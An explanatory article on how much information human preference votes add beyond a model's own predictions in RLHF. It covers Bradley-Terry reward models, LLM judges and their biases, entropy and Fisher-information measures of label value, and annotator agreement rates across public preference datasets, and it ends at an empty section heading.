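# When human preference labels add information that a model's own predictions lack

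## What is a preference label, and what can a model guess without one?

A preference label records one person's judgment about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants buy these labels in bulk because nobody has found a formula for what makes an answer good. Most people can compare two answers far more easily than they can define quality or write the ideal answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, turns these comparisons into a score that a computer can optimise.

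Language models can now often predict which response people would prefer, at a small fraction of the price of asking people. Anyone with a budget for human judgments therefore has to decide where a human label would still add information.

### From one prompt to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, illustrates the effect of style with a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A warm response (A) might call the worry normal and suggest a single practice run, then rest. A blunt response (B) might tell the user to rehearse, sleep and stop fretting. The prompt and its two responses make up one *item*. Both responses usually come from the model that the developer is training, or from a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on one model's text transfer imperfectly to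 another's.

An annotator, typically a paid worker, reads two responses and records a preference. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and reduced each answer to a choice of A or B before training. That choice is the preference label, or *vote*. It records only which response the annotator found better, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

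Suppose five annotators vote on the item, four for A and one for B. They are a sample from some larger population, such as all English-speaking users of the assistant, and the *vote share* is the fraction of that population that would prefer A. Four votes out of five suggest a share near 0.8, but only weakly, because a population split 60 to 40 for A would also produce four or more votes for A about a third of the time. An item is *contested* when the vote share is near one half, and a *consensus item* is one on which nearly everyone would vote the same way.

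Much of this detail never reaches the training data. The *majority label* is the single answer left after merging the votes. Here it is "A", as it would be after a vote of five to zero. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or publish one merged label.

The developer next trains a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links these numbers to votes:

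P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the warm response scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.6, the difference is 1.4, exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, and the predicted probability of a vote for the warm response is about 0.80. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. At a prediction of 0.80 for A, the penalty is 0.22 for a vote for A and 1.62 for a vote for B. The correction after each vote is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other response, so a vote for B lowers the gap between the scores four times as much as a vote for A raises it. With four votes for A to every vote for B, the corrections cancel and the prediction stays at 0.80. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025)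 gives the general result that minimising this penalty is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, between the human votes and the model's predictions. A reward model's output can therefore serve as a predicted vote share, provided that the training data includes the individual votes. If the data includes only majority labels, every correction on this item moves the prediction towards A.

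In the last stage, the assistant generates several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads most of these responses. The five votes about the nervous presenter affect the assistant only through what the reward model has learned from them, and from thousands of other votes, about warmth, length or candour in general. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, using the votes to determine which response in each pair to make more likely.

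### Predicting the votes

A *distributional prior* is a model's predicted distribution of human votes on an item, made before anyone votes. With two responses and no ties, it is a single number, such as 0.8 for A. A developer can get that number in three ways.

The cheapest way to guess which response people would prefer is to prompt a language model to compare the responses. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time.

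If four in five people prefer A on every item, two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a predictor that always picks A agrees with a randomly drawn person 80% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by knowing what the majority prefers, without knowing how large the minority is.

A distributional prior has to include the size of the minority, which a one-word verdict leaves out. A developer can ask the judge for a percentage, read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B", or run the judge many times and count its verdicts. Each method yields a number between 0 and 1, but that number may reflect the model's own inconsistency more than disagreement among people. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed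 the same in only 65% of cases. The developer also needs to specify whose votes the number should predict, and a prompt that asks only which response is "better" doesn't do that. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, concludes that perceiving a response's qualities more sharply does not settle whose standards a judge should apply, and recommends stating which qualities take priority.

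A reward model trained on other items can predict vote shares more directly, since the Bradley-Terry formula converts its two scores into a predicted share. It still depends on human labels, because people voted on the items in its training set. The method relies on those votes carrying over to new items, and its predictions depend on who voted and on any merging of the votes the developer did afterwards.

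The remaining option is to ask a panel of different models about the item and use their vote share as the prior, so seven votes out of ten for A gives 0.7. This works only if models differ from one another in roughly the way that people do, and the early evidence is discouraging. Zheng and colleagues compared models' verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another in 94% to 96% of cases but with the human voters in only 83% to 87%. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers, which makes the models look more unanimous than they were. Even so, a panel of those three would often have voted unanimously where the visitors were split.

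### How far developers rely on AI feedback

Developers' documents from 2026 show models doing much of the judging, with people still involved. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes dropping the conventional reward model. For tasks with no checkable answer, the model that writes the responses also grades them using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its grading. According to the report, this approach achieved strong results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

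In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still listed "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through outside data platforms. None of these documents gives the proportions of human and AI preference data, and Lambert describes the exact balance behind the latest models as unknown.

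The price difference explains much of the shift toward AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent, so one human label costs as much as at least a hundred AI labels. The textbook also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. Averaging many labels reduces noise but not bias, which is a reason to keep paying for some human labels.

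### Surprise or noise

Contested items are the obvious ones to pay people to label. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and one response says Canberra while the other says Sydney, any capable model will predict that nearly everyone who checks will vote for Canberra. Paying someone to confirm that adds almost no information. The next vote is harder to predict for the nervous presenter, because some people want sympathy and others want to be told to get on with it. If a label is worth the information it adds to a prediction the model has already made, which information theory measures in bits, then human labels should be worth most where people disagree.

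For decades, builders of language datasets treated disagreement among annotators as a defect. They took a split vote to mean that someone had misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, or that the two responses were too alike to tell apart. On this view, contested items are the worst ones to spend money on, because the votes are effectively random and a reward model can learn nothing from them.

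Xu and colleagues argue against treating all disagreement as noise. They separate annotation error, which clearer guidelines or better training can reduce, from what they call human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity in the task or real differences between people. They cite Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several votes per item. The analysis found that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the items and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely error. This is good evidence that disagreement is not all noise, but it does not show that another vote on a disputed item is worth collecting, because a model may already be able to predict the disagreement even when people have good reasons for it.

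In the best-known early result on LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. This result fits either intuition. GPT-4 may have lacked information about the close pairs that more human labels could have supplied. But if people split 70 to 30 on those pairs, no predictor could have scored above 70%.

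### Three things a label buyer may want

Whether a contested item repays the cost of labelling also depends on what the buyer means to do with the votes.

A buyer may want only *the majority's choice*, for instance to train an assistant that gives everybody the same default answer. If the true vote share is 0.55, a single vote identifies the majority 55% of the time and the majority of five votes does so 59% of the time, so the four extra votes help very little. Choosing the wrong answer also does little harm, since it disappoints 55% of people instead of 45%. The votes help far more when the model predicts an even split but the true share is 0.9, because five votes then identify the majority 99% of the time.

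Another buyer may want *the full vote share*, to know when the assistant should offer alternatives or ask what the user prefers. If the model predicts 0.95 for an item and the true share is 0.6, human votes would correct a large error for this buyer. They would change nothing for a buyer who wants only the majority preference, because the model already has that right. If the model had correctly predicted 0.6, the next vote would be hard to predict but would barely change the estimate.

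A third use is *ranking two systems*, as when a developer has to decide whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one. The ranking depends on an average over many items, so scattered errors in a judge's verdicts largely cancel. This helps to explain why Zheng and colleagues found that the win rates of whole systems under LLM judges closely matched those under human voters. Errors that consistently favor one system remain in the average. In the same experiments, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, although the data were too limited to establish self-preference as the cause. Such a bias distorts the ranking as much when it occurs on items people agree on as on items that divide them, so a developer who wants to measure it may do better with human votes on a random sample of items than with votes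 on the divisive ones.

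## How much does one more human label tell you?

The value of another vote depends on how uncertain the developer's estimate of the vote share is, which is a separate matter from how evenly people split. If ten thousand people have already voted on the nervous presenter and split evenly, the next vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it will barely change the estimate. The argument for labelling contested items wrongly assumes that the least predictable votes are the most informative.

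### Surprise and information

Information theory measures the unpredictability of a vote by its *entropy*. If the vote goes to response A with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A vote that goes to A 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and a vote whose outcome is certain has 0 bits.

Write t for the vote share. So far the distributional prior has been a single number, the model's best guess at t. To work out what a vote would add, the developer also needs to know how firm that guess is, which takes a probability for every value that t might have. The information that one vote carries about t is then

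I = H(E[t]) − E[H(t)]

where E[...] means the average over the possible values of t, weighted by their probabilities. The term H(E[t]) is the entropy of the next vote as things stand. The term E[H(t)] is the entropy that would remain, on average, if somebody told the developer the exact vote share. What is left after the subtraction is the part of the surprise that comes from not knowing the share.

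Suppose a developer is sure that the share is either 0.05 or 0.95 and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the model's prediction is 50% and the next vote has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning the share would reduce that entropy to 0.29 bits, whichever value it is, so the vote carries 0.71 bits of information about the share. Now suppose the developer is sure that the share is exactly 0.5. The prediction is still 50% and the next vote still has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the share removes none of it, so the vote carries no information about the share.

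Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this difference to choose which examples to label. They wanted the expected fall in uncertainty about a model's parameters once a label arrives, which is hard to compute directly, so they rewrote it as the difference between two entropies of the label, which is easy to compute. They also extended the method to preferences between pairs. The unknown in their version is the whole model rather than the share on one item, so a vote can also be useful for what it reveals about other items. They also explain that choosing examples by H(E[t]) alone can repeatedly select ones with noisy outcomes, because H(E[t]) doesn't separate that noise from uncertainty about the model's parameters.

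### Three items with the same prediction

The Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient prior over t. It works as though a votes for A and b votes for B had already come in. Its average is a / (a + b), and another vote for A turns it into Beta(a + 1, b). The parameters needn't be whole numbers, and when both are below 1, the probability is concentrated near 0 and 1.

Take three items on which the model's best guess is 50%.

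For the nervous presenter, the developer has evidence equivalent to a hundred earlier votes split evenly. The prior is Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95% of its probability on shares between 0.4 and 0.6.

Another item compares two jokes in a style for which the developer has no voting data. The audience may all prefer the same joke or split in any proportion, and a Beta(1, 1) distribution treats every possible split as equally likely.

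The last case compares two translations into a language that the model handles badly. Any native speaker would see that one of them is nonsense, but the model can't tell which. Beta(0.1, 0.1) describes this situation, with about three quarters of its probability on shares below 0.05 or above 0.95.

| Item | Prior | Entropy of the next vote | Entropy left if the share were known | Information in one vote | Prediction after one vote for A |
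|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter | Beta(50, 50) | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits | 50.5% |
| Jokes | Beta(1, 1) | 1 bit | 0.721 bits | 0.279 bits | 66.7% |
| Translations | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1 bit | 0.194 bits | 0.806 bits | 91.7% |

These values, converted to bits, come from a closed formula in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018). One vote on the translations carries more than a hundred times as much information as one on the presenter, although the model's prediction is the same for both. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the uncertainty that more data could remove tends to grow as both parameters shrink towards zero, while the uncertainty that no data can remove dominates as they become large. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied the same measure to classifying galaxies, attributes high information to confident disagreement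 between possible models. The translation item fits that description because "everyone prefers A" and "everyone prefers B" both make confident predictions, and one vote nearly decides between them.

It also follows that the item most worth a first vote is one on which people nearly agree, as the native speakers do. A model may predict 50% because people are divided or because it lacks information about their preferences, and the prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two.

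The translation item loses its advantage by the third vote. A second vote on it gives 0.22 bits on average and a third gives 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 bits from a vote on the jokes. On the presenter item, the second vote gives the same 0.007 bits as the first.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to using I as a measure of ignorance. They argue that such a measure should be highest at Beta(1, 1), which statisticians usually take to represent knowing nothing. But I reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the share is certain to be either 0 or 1, a case in which the developer already knows a great deal. This is a fair objection to calling I a measure of ignorance, but it matters less to somebody buying labels, who wants to know how much one vote would reveal. A vote does reveal more when the only open question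 is which way everybody leans. Their other criticism matters more here. Both entropies depend on the learner's own beliefs about t, so if those beliefs are wrong, the estimate of what a vote can add is wrong too.

### A confident prior that is wrong

Suppose the model predicts that 5% of people will prefer response A, with confidence equivalent to a hundred votes, so the prior is Beta(5, 95). In fact, 95% prefer A. Perhaps the model predicts a preference for B because it is longer, but people find it padded.

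By the formula, a vote on this item carries 0.007 bits, the same as a vote on the presenter. A developer who ranked items by I would put both at the bottom of the list. Yet the model's prediction could hardly be worse. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real share q and the predicted share p is

q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With q = 0.95 and p = 0.05, this comes to 3.8 bits, which is the model's average extra penalty per human vote compared with a model that predicts the correct share.

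A few human votes can expose this error. If the share were 5%, two votes out of two would go to A once in 400 tries, compared with nine times in ten if the share were 95%. But the developer has to treat those votes as a test of the prior. If they just average the votes with a prior worth a hundred votes, one vote for A moves the estimate from 5% to 5.9%, and it takes about a hundred real votes to reach one half.

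The quantity I measures how informative a vote is only if the prior is sound. It identifies items where the model's prediction is uncertain but misses those where the prediction is confident and wrong. No calculation from the prior alone can find these confident errors, which is a reason to collect some votes on items that look settled.

### Why close pairs look best when training a reward model

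Research on reward models often reaches the opposite recommendation, that people should compare pairs the model rates as close. It rests on a different measure. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat each response as a list of numerical features, such as those in the last layer of a language model, and the reward as a weighted sum of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the *Fisher information* that a set of comparisons carries about the weights is

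Σ (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ p(1 − p)

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the features of the two responses and p is the probability of a vote for the first. The more Fisher information there is, the more precisely the votes determine the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0475 at 95%, so for the same difference in features a vote on an evenly split item counts for about five times as much as one at 95%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided item to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result says little about the strength of either.

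The information gained from another label also depends on how much the two responses differ. If they are near-copies, Φ₁ − Φ₂ is close to zero and the label adds almost no information, even if people split evenly. In the nervous presenter example, the warm and blunt responses differ a great deal and people still divide over them. Votes on that item therefore help estimate how much warmth people will trade for candour, and the reward model can apply that estimate to other prompts.

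Fisher information here measures how much a vote improves the estimate of the score gap, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a vote share. The conversion is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Moving the share from 50% to 52% takes a change of 0.08 in the gap, while moving it from 95% to 97% takes 0.53. A hundred votes therefore estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.20 on an evenly split item and 0.46 on an item at 95%. The standard error of the share is 5 percentage points at an even split but only 2.2 at 95%. If t is the vote share, each vote carries t(1 − t) of information about the gap and 1 / (t(1 − t)) about the share. Given the same two items, a developer who needs accurate scores for reinforcement learning and one who needs accurate vote shares can rightly prefer different ones.

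Fisher information also leaves out what the developer already knows. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, show that several selection methods built on it are approximations to the information measure that Houlsby and colleagues used. For one item with a fairly narrow prior, the approximation is

I ≈ ½ log₂(1 + Fisher information × prior variance of the score gap)

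The presenter has the highest possible Fisher information, 0.25, but its prior variance is only about 0.04. Their product is 0.01, for which the formula gives 0.007 bits, matching the table. The confidently wrong prior has lower Fisher information and higher variance, and the product is again 0.01. When a prior is worth a hundred votes, the next vote adds about 0.007 bits whatever the share is. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), a method for choosing which pairs to compare, likewise finds high expected information both in pairs with similar scores and in pairs whose score difference is very uncertain. Kirsch and Gal warn that the approximation can fail badly when the prior isn't narrow, which is the case for the translations.

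In practice nobody knows p, so developers use the model's own prediction. This brings back the earlier blind spot, because a wrong prediction of 5% gives p(1 − p) = 0.0475, the same value as the correct 95%. The best rule for choosing pairs can also depend on noise. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings and found that an entropy-based rule was the most accurate at low to moderate noise, but another rule produced better rankings at the highest noise.

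### Votes needed to find the majority

A buyer who wants to know only the majority's choice might measure an item by how many votes it takes to identify that choice reliably. By this standard, close items use most of the budget. With n votes and a true share of 0.55, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5 / √n. For the observed majority to be right 95% of the time, the margin of 0.05 must be at least 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 270 votes. The number falls to about 65 at a share of 0.6, nine at 0.75, and three at 0.9. Lambert estimates that each label costs a dollar or more, so settling one 55-to-45 item would cost at least $270.

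The number of votes needed therefore measures difficulty, which is a poor guide to value. Suppose a buyer starts with no idea which response is more popular and follows one vote. If 55% of people prefer the more popular response, that vote raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to 55%. Choosing it pleases an extra 10% of people, so the expected gain is half a percentage point. If 90% prefer it, the chance rises from 50% to 90% and choosing it pleases an extra 80%, for an expected gain of 32 points.

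Before the vote, the buyer doesn't know the share and has to average over the prior. On the three items with a 50% prediction, following one vote raises the proportion of people who get the response they prefer from 50% to 50.5% for the presenter, 66.7% for the jokes and 91.7% for the translations. These percentages match the updated predictions in the table, and ranking the items by them gives the same order as ranking by I.

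The measures appeared to conflict because they hold different things fixed. The count of 270 votes is the number needed to identify the winner at a given vote share. Fisher information is also calculated at a given share, but it measures how precisely a vote determines the score gap. The quantity I is calculated from what the developer believes before anyone votes. A close item can require many votes to settle, and those votes can supply useful evidence about a reward model's weights, even if they add nothing to what the developer already knows about the item's vote share.

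### The fall in log loss

Calculations from a prior are only as good as the prior, so a developer will want to check them against real votes. The penalty used to train reward models, known as *log loss*, makes this possible. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied how well a few annotators' votes predict the votes of others. Let V(k) be the average log loss of the best possible predictions from k votes. Then

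V(k) − V(k + 1) = I(Y; R | X)

where Y is the outcome to predict, R is the additional vote and X is everything known before it arrives. The right-hand side is a *conditional mutual information*, the information that R carries about Y once X is known. If Y is the vote share itself and X contains only the prior, this is the quantity I from the start of the section.

Developers never observe the share, but they can hold back one person's vote and predict it. With no other votes on the jokes, the best prediction is 50% and the loss is 1 bit. After one vote, the best prediction is two-to-one odds that the held-back vote favours the same joke, and the average loss falls to 0.918 bits. This improvement of 0.082 bits is smaller than the 0.279 bits in the table because a single held-back vote is only a rough indication of the share. If developers hold back and predict the votes of a whole panel instead,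 the improvement approaches 0.279 bits as the panel gets larger. One vote reduces the loss on the next by 0.59 bits for the translations and by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for the presenter.

Real models don't make the best possible predictions. Wen and colleagues show that the measured fall in loss is then

I(Y; R | X) + ε(k) − ε(k + 1)

where ε(k) is the extra loss that comes from the model's errors when it has k votes. This formula accounts for the confidently wrong prior. If the share is fixed at 95%, one person's vote says nothing further about the next person's, so the mutual information is zero. The loss still falls, from 4.11 to 3.89 bits after one vote, because the vote has corrected the model a little. By the model's own calculation, the fall would have been less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A measured gain from human votes can therefore be much greater than the gain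 a model predicts, and the difference is itself evidence that the prior is wrong.

The error terms can also make an extra vote look less useful than it is. Wen and colleagues simulated panels of three annotators with a known true distribution and trained simple predictors on them. With 300 training examples, an extra vote appeared to make the predictions worse at some point in four runs out of five. With 3,000 examples, this never happened. An extra vote can't reduce the information available, so the apparent harm came from training the predictors on too little data. On real emotion labels, the first vote on an item reduced the loss in predicting a held-back vote about three times as much as the second did.

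### How much weight the model's guess should get

Once human votes arrive, the developer has to combine them with the model's prediction. An early proposal for reward models came from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*. Raters in their scheme don't compare two responses. Each places a single response in one of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with two of harmlessness, and the reward model learns to predict the proportion of people who would choose each category. When another person rates the response, the proportion for a category becomes

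(old proportion × number of earlier raters + new rating) / (number of earlier raters + 1)

with the new rating equal to 1 for the category that the person chose and 0 for the others. Li and colleagues call this a Bayesian updater. It is a running average, and with two categories it gives the same estimate as updating a Beta prior whose parameters count the earlier raters. They had no real crowd, so they used a commercial language model to play people of various kinds. Their experiments consequently don't show how well real votes correct a model's guess.

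The formula is easy to apply when the earlier raters are real people. When they are simulated, the developer has to decide how many real people they count as. Suppose support for A is 5% among a hundred simulated raters, and five real people then all vote for A. The estimate rises to only 9.5% if each simulated rater counts as one person, but to 24% if the hundred together count as twenty.

One possible way to weight a model's prediction is to ask the model how sure it is. *LLM-Prior* (2025) had a language model turn verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta priors. A description from someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair produced Beta(5, 5), and one from someone very certain that it favoured heads produced Beta(18, 2). After eight heads and two tails, these became Beta(13, 7) and Beta(26, 4). The arithmetic is correct, but the strength of each prior came from the confidence expressed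 in the description, and the procedure doesn't test whether that confidence was justified.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate the weight from data. They take questions that real people have already answered, simulate answers with a model, and find how many simulated answers they can use before the margin of error becomes too narrow to include the human result on most questions. They deliberately widen the margins and, after adjusting for this, treat that number as the number of real respondents the model is worth. OpenAI's GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion surveys, the most of the eight models they tested. On whether pupils would answer school mathematics questions correctly, the models were worth about 20 people or fewer. Generating more simulated answers doesn't raise these figures, because the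 extra answers only give a more precise estimate of the model's own average. The surveys didn't ask about AI responses, but the method would work for any set of items with enough human votes. A typical value across many questions can still hide a few on which the model is badly wrong.

Annotators make errors, which limit how much information a vote can carry. If an annotator presses the wrong button one time in ten, a vote carries at most 0.53 bits about what people prefer, even on an item like the translations. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) updates on human and LLM judgments together, while estimating each annotator's pattern of errors and each judge's tendency to favor whichever response comes first. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no number of votes without a tie option can show whether people disagree about an item or are mostly indifferent. A 50% share may mean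 that half the population firmly prefers each response, or that nine people in ten see no difference and guess. An assistant should probably offer both answers in the first case but needn't in the second.

The table below compares the actual vote share with the model's prediction of it. The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is the amount by which better predictions could reduce log loss per vote. The developer can see the prediction but must collect votes to learn which column an item belongs in.

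| | The model's prediction is right | The model's prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** (95% prefer A) | The model predicts 95%. The gap is zero, and votes confirm what the developer already had. | The model predicts 5%. The gap is 3.8 bits. Two or three votes usually expose the error, and correcting it changes which response most people get. |
| **People split** (50% prefer A) | The model predicts 50%. The gap is zero. Each vote is a coin toss, though votes may still refine a reward model's weights. | The model predicts 95%. The gap is 1.2 bits. Five votes include at least two for B about 81% of the time, against 2% if the model were right. The correction helps a buyer who wants the vote share and does little for one who wants only the majority's choice. |

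## How often do annotators disagree about AI responses, and why?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI responses choose the same one roughly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset. We can't tell from this average how many pairs are contested, or whether people disagree because they want different things or because each person might choose differently if asked again.

### What an agreement rate measures

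Raw agreement is the proportion of pairs of votes on the same item that match. If a share t of annotators vote for one response and the rest vote for the other, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability t² + (1 − t)², which equals 1 − 2t(1 − t). In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Very different datasets can produce a 73% agreement rate between annotators. Two annotators would agree that often if people split 84 to 16 on every item (0.84² + 0.16²), or if 46% of items were unanimous and people split evenly on the other 54% (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5). A model that always picks the majority's choice would match a random annotator 84% of the time on the first dataset but only 73% on the second. An LLM judge that scores 73% could therefore improve by eleven points on the first dataset but not at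 all on the second.

It takes at least four votes per item to tell these datasets apart. A third vote doesn't help, because three people vote unanimously with probability 1 − 3t(1 − t), which depends on the same product, t(1 − t), as pairwise agreement.

| Votes per item | Pattern | Every item splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both agree | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | All agree | 60% | 60% |
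| 4 | All agree | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | Two against two | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | Three against two | 18% | 34% |

Chance-corrected statistics address a different problem, which is that people who vote at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators choose A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a raw rate of 73% becomes a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

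Kappa can be zero even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. This is rarely a problem in preference data because either response can come first, which keeps the labels A and B about equally common.

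Many preference datasets also record how much better one response is. Researchers then often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and can handle any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. Weighted statistics mix disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how much better it is. On a scale from −3 to 3, votes of +1 and +3 favour the same response, yet they lower a weighted kappa at least as much as votes of −1 and +1, which favour different responses. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted into the proportion of people who chose the same response.

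### Agreement in preference datasets

The early figures are now mainly of historical interest because they concern much weaker models. OpenAI's figure was 73%, and Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course vote again on 720 of Anthropic's items, with two people voting on each. The annotators could choose A, B or neither, and they made the same choice 59% of the time. In many of the mismatches, one annotator chose neither, and only 19% of the items had one vote for A and one for B.

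*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed individual annotators' judgments in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the paper treated the difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a preference. It called an item *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

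Those percentages don't measure how many items are contested. If 88% of people preferred the same response on every item, four votes would still include a dissenter about 40% of the time, even though opinion wouldn't be close to evenly split on any item. If people were evenly split on an item, all four votes would still match one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter, more informative count. On 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

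Newer datasets appear to show far more agreement, largely because their publishers first removed much of the disagreement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of the raw votes was 0.489. They then kept the three most similar votes on each item and dropped the 10% of items where those votes were still more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the items whose votes averaged to a tie, 22% of the total, raised it to 0.878.

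Keeping only the most similar votes can create agreement where none exists. If five people chose between A and B at random, at least three would always make the same choice, so the three most similar votes would always agree. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but the published kappa still reflects the filtering as well as the annotators' agreement.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter in *HelpSteer3-Preference* on more than 40,000 items, many of which went to specialists in science, programming or a particular language. They report a kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter together. This figure leaves out the votes and items with the most disagreement, so comparing it with MultiPref's 0.268 does not show that specialists rarely disagree.

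The original HelpSteer2 release also lacked much of the data on annotator disagreement. It contained about 10,000 of the 12,000 items that Zhang and colleagues later examined, because its creators had excluded those with high disagreement. According to Xu and colleagues, it also gave only average scores, and a later update added the individual ratings.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought out disagreement for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries and encouraging many of them to discuss values or controversial topics. The dataset has detailed information about individuals, but each participant rated answers to their own prompts. Because different people didn't judge the same item, it has no rate of agreement between them.

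| Dataset | What annotators did | People per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (historical) | Ranked several responses | Mostly one | About 73% raw |
| Anthropic, 2022 (historical) | Compared two responses | One | About 63% raw, researchers against crowdworkers |
| Anthropic items, redone by Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chose A, B or neither | Two | 59% raw; weighted kappa 0.40 |
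| MultiPref | Chose A, B or a tie, with strength | Four | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% diverging |
| HelpSteer2 | Rated each response from 1 to 5 | Three to five | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% diverging |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared on a six-step scale | Three to five | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.843 to 0.878 filtered |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compared on a six-step scale | Three to five | Weighted kappa 0.890 filtered |
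| PRISM | Rated answers to their own prompts from 1 to 100 | One | Not measurable |

Some of the variation comes from how companies recruit and train annotators. In HelpSteer3, workers from one supplier usually rated one response "better" than the other, while workers from another supplier, who handled the multilingual items, mostly gave ratings at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and led to more similar responses.

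### Ten reasons for disagreement

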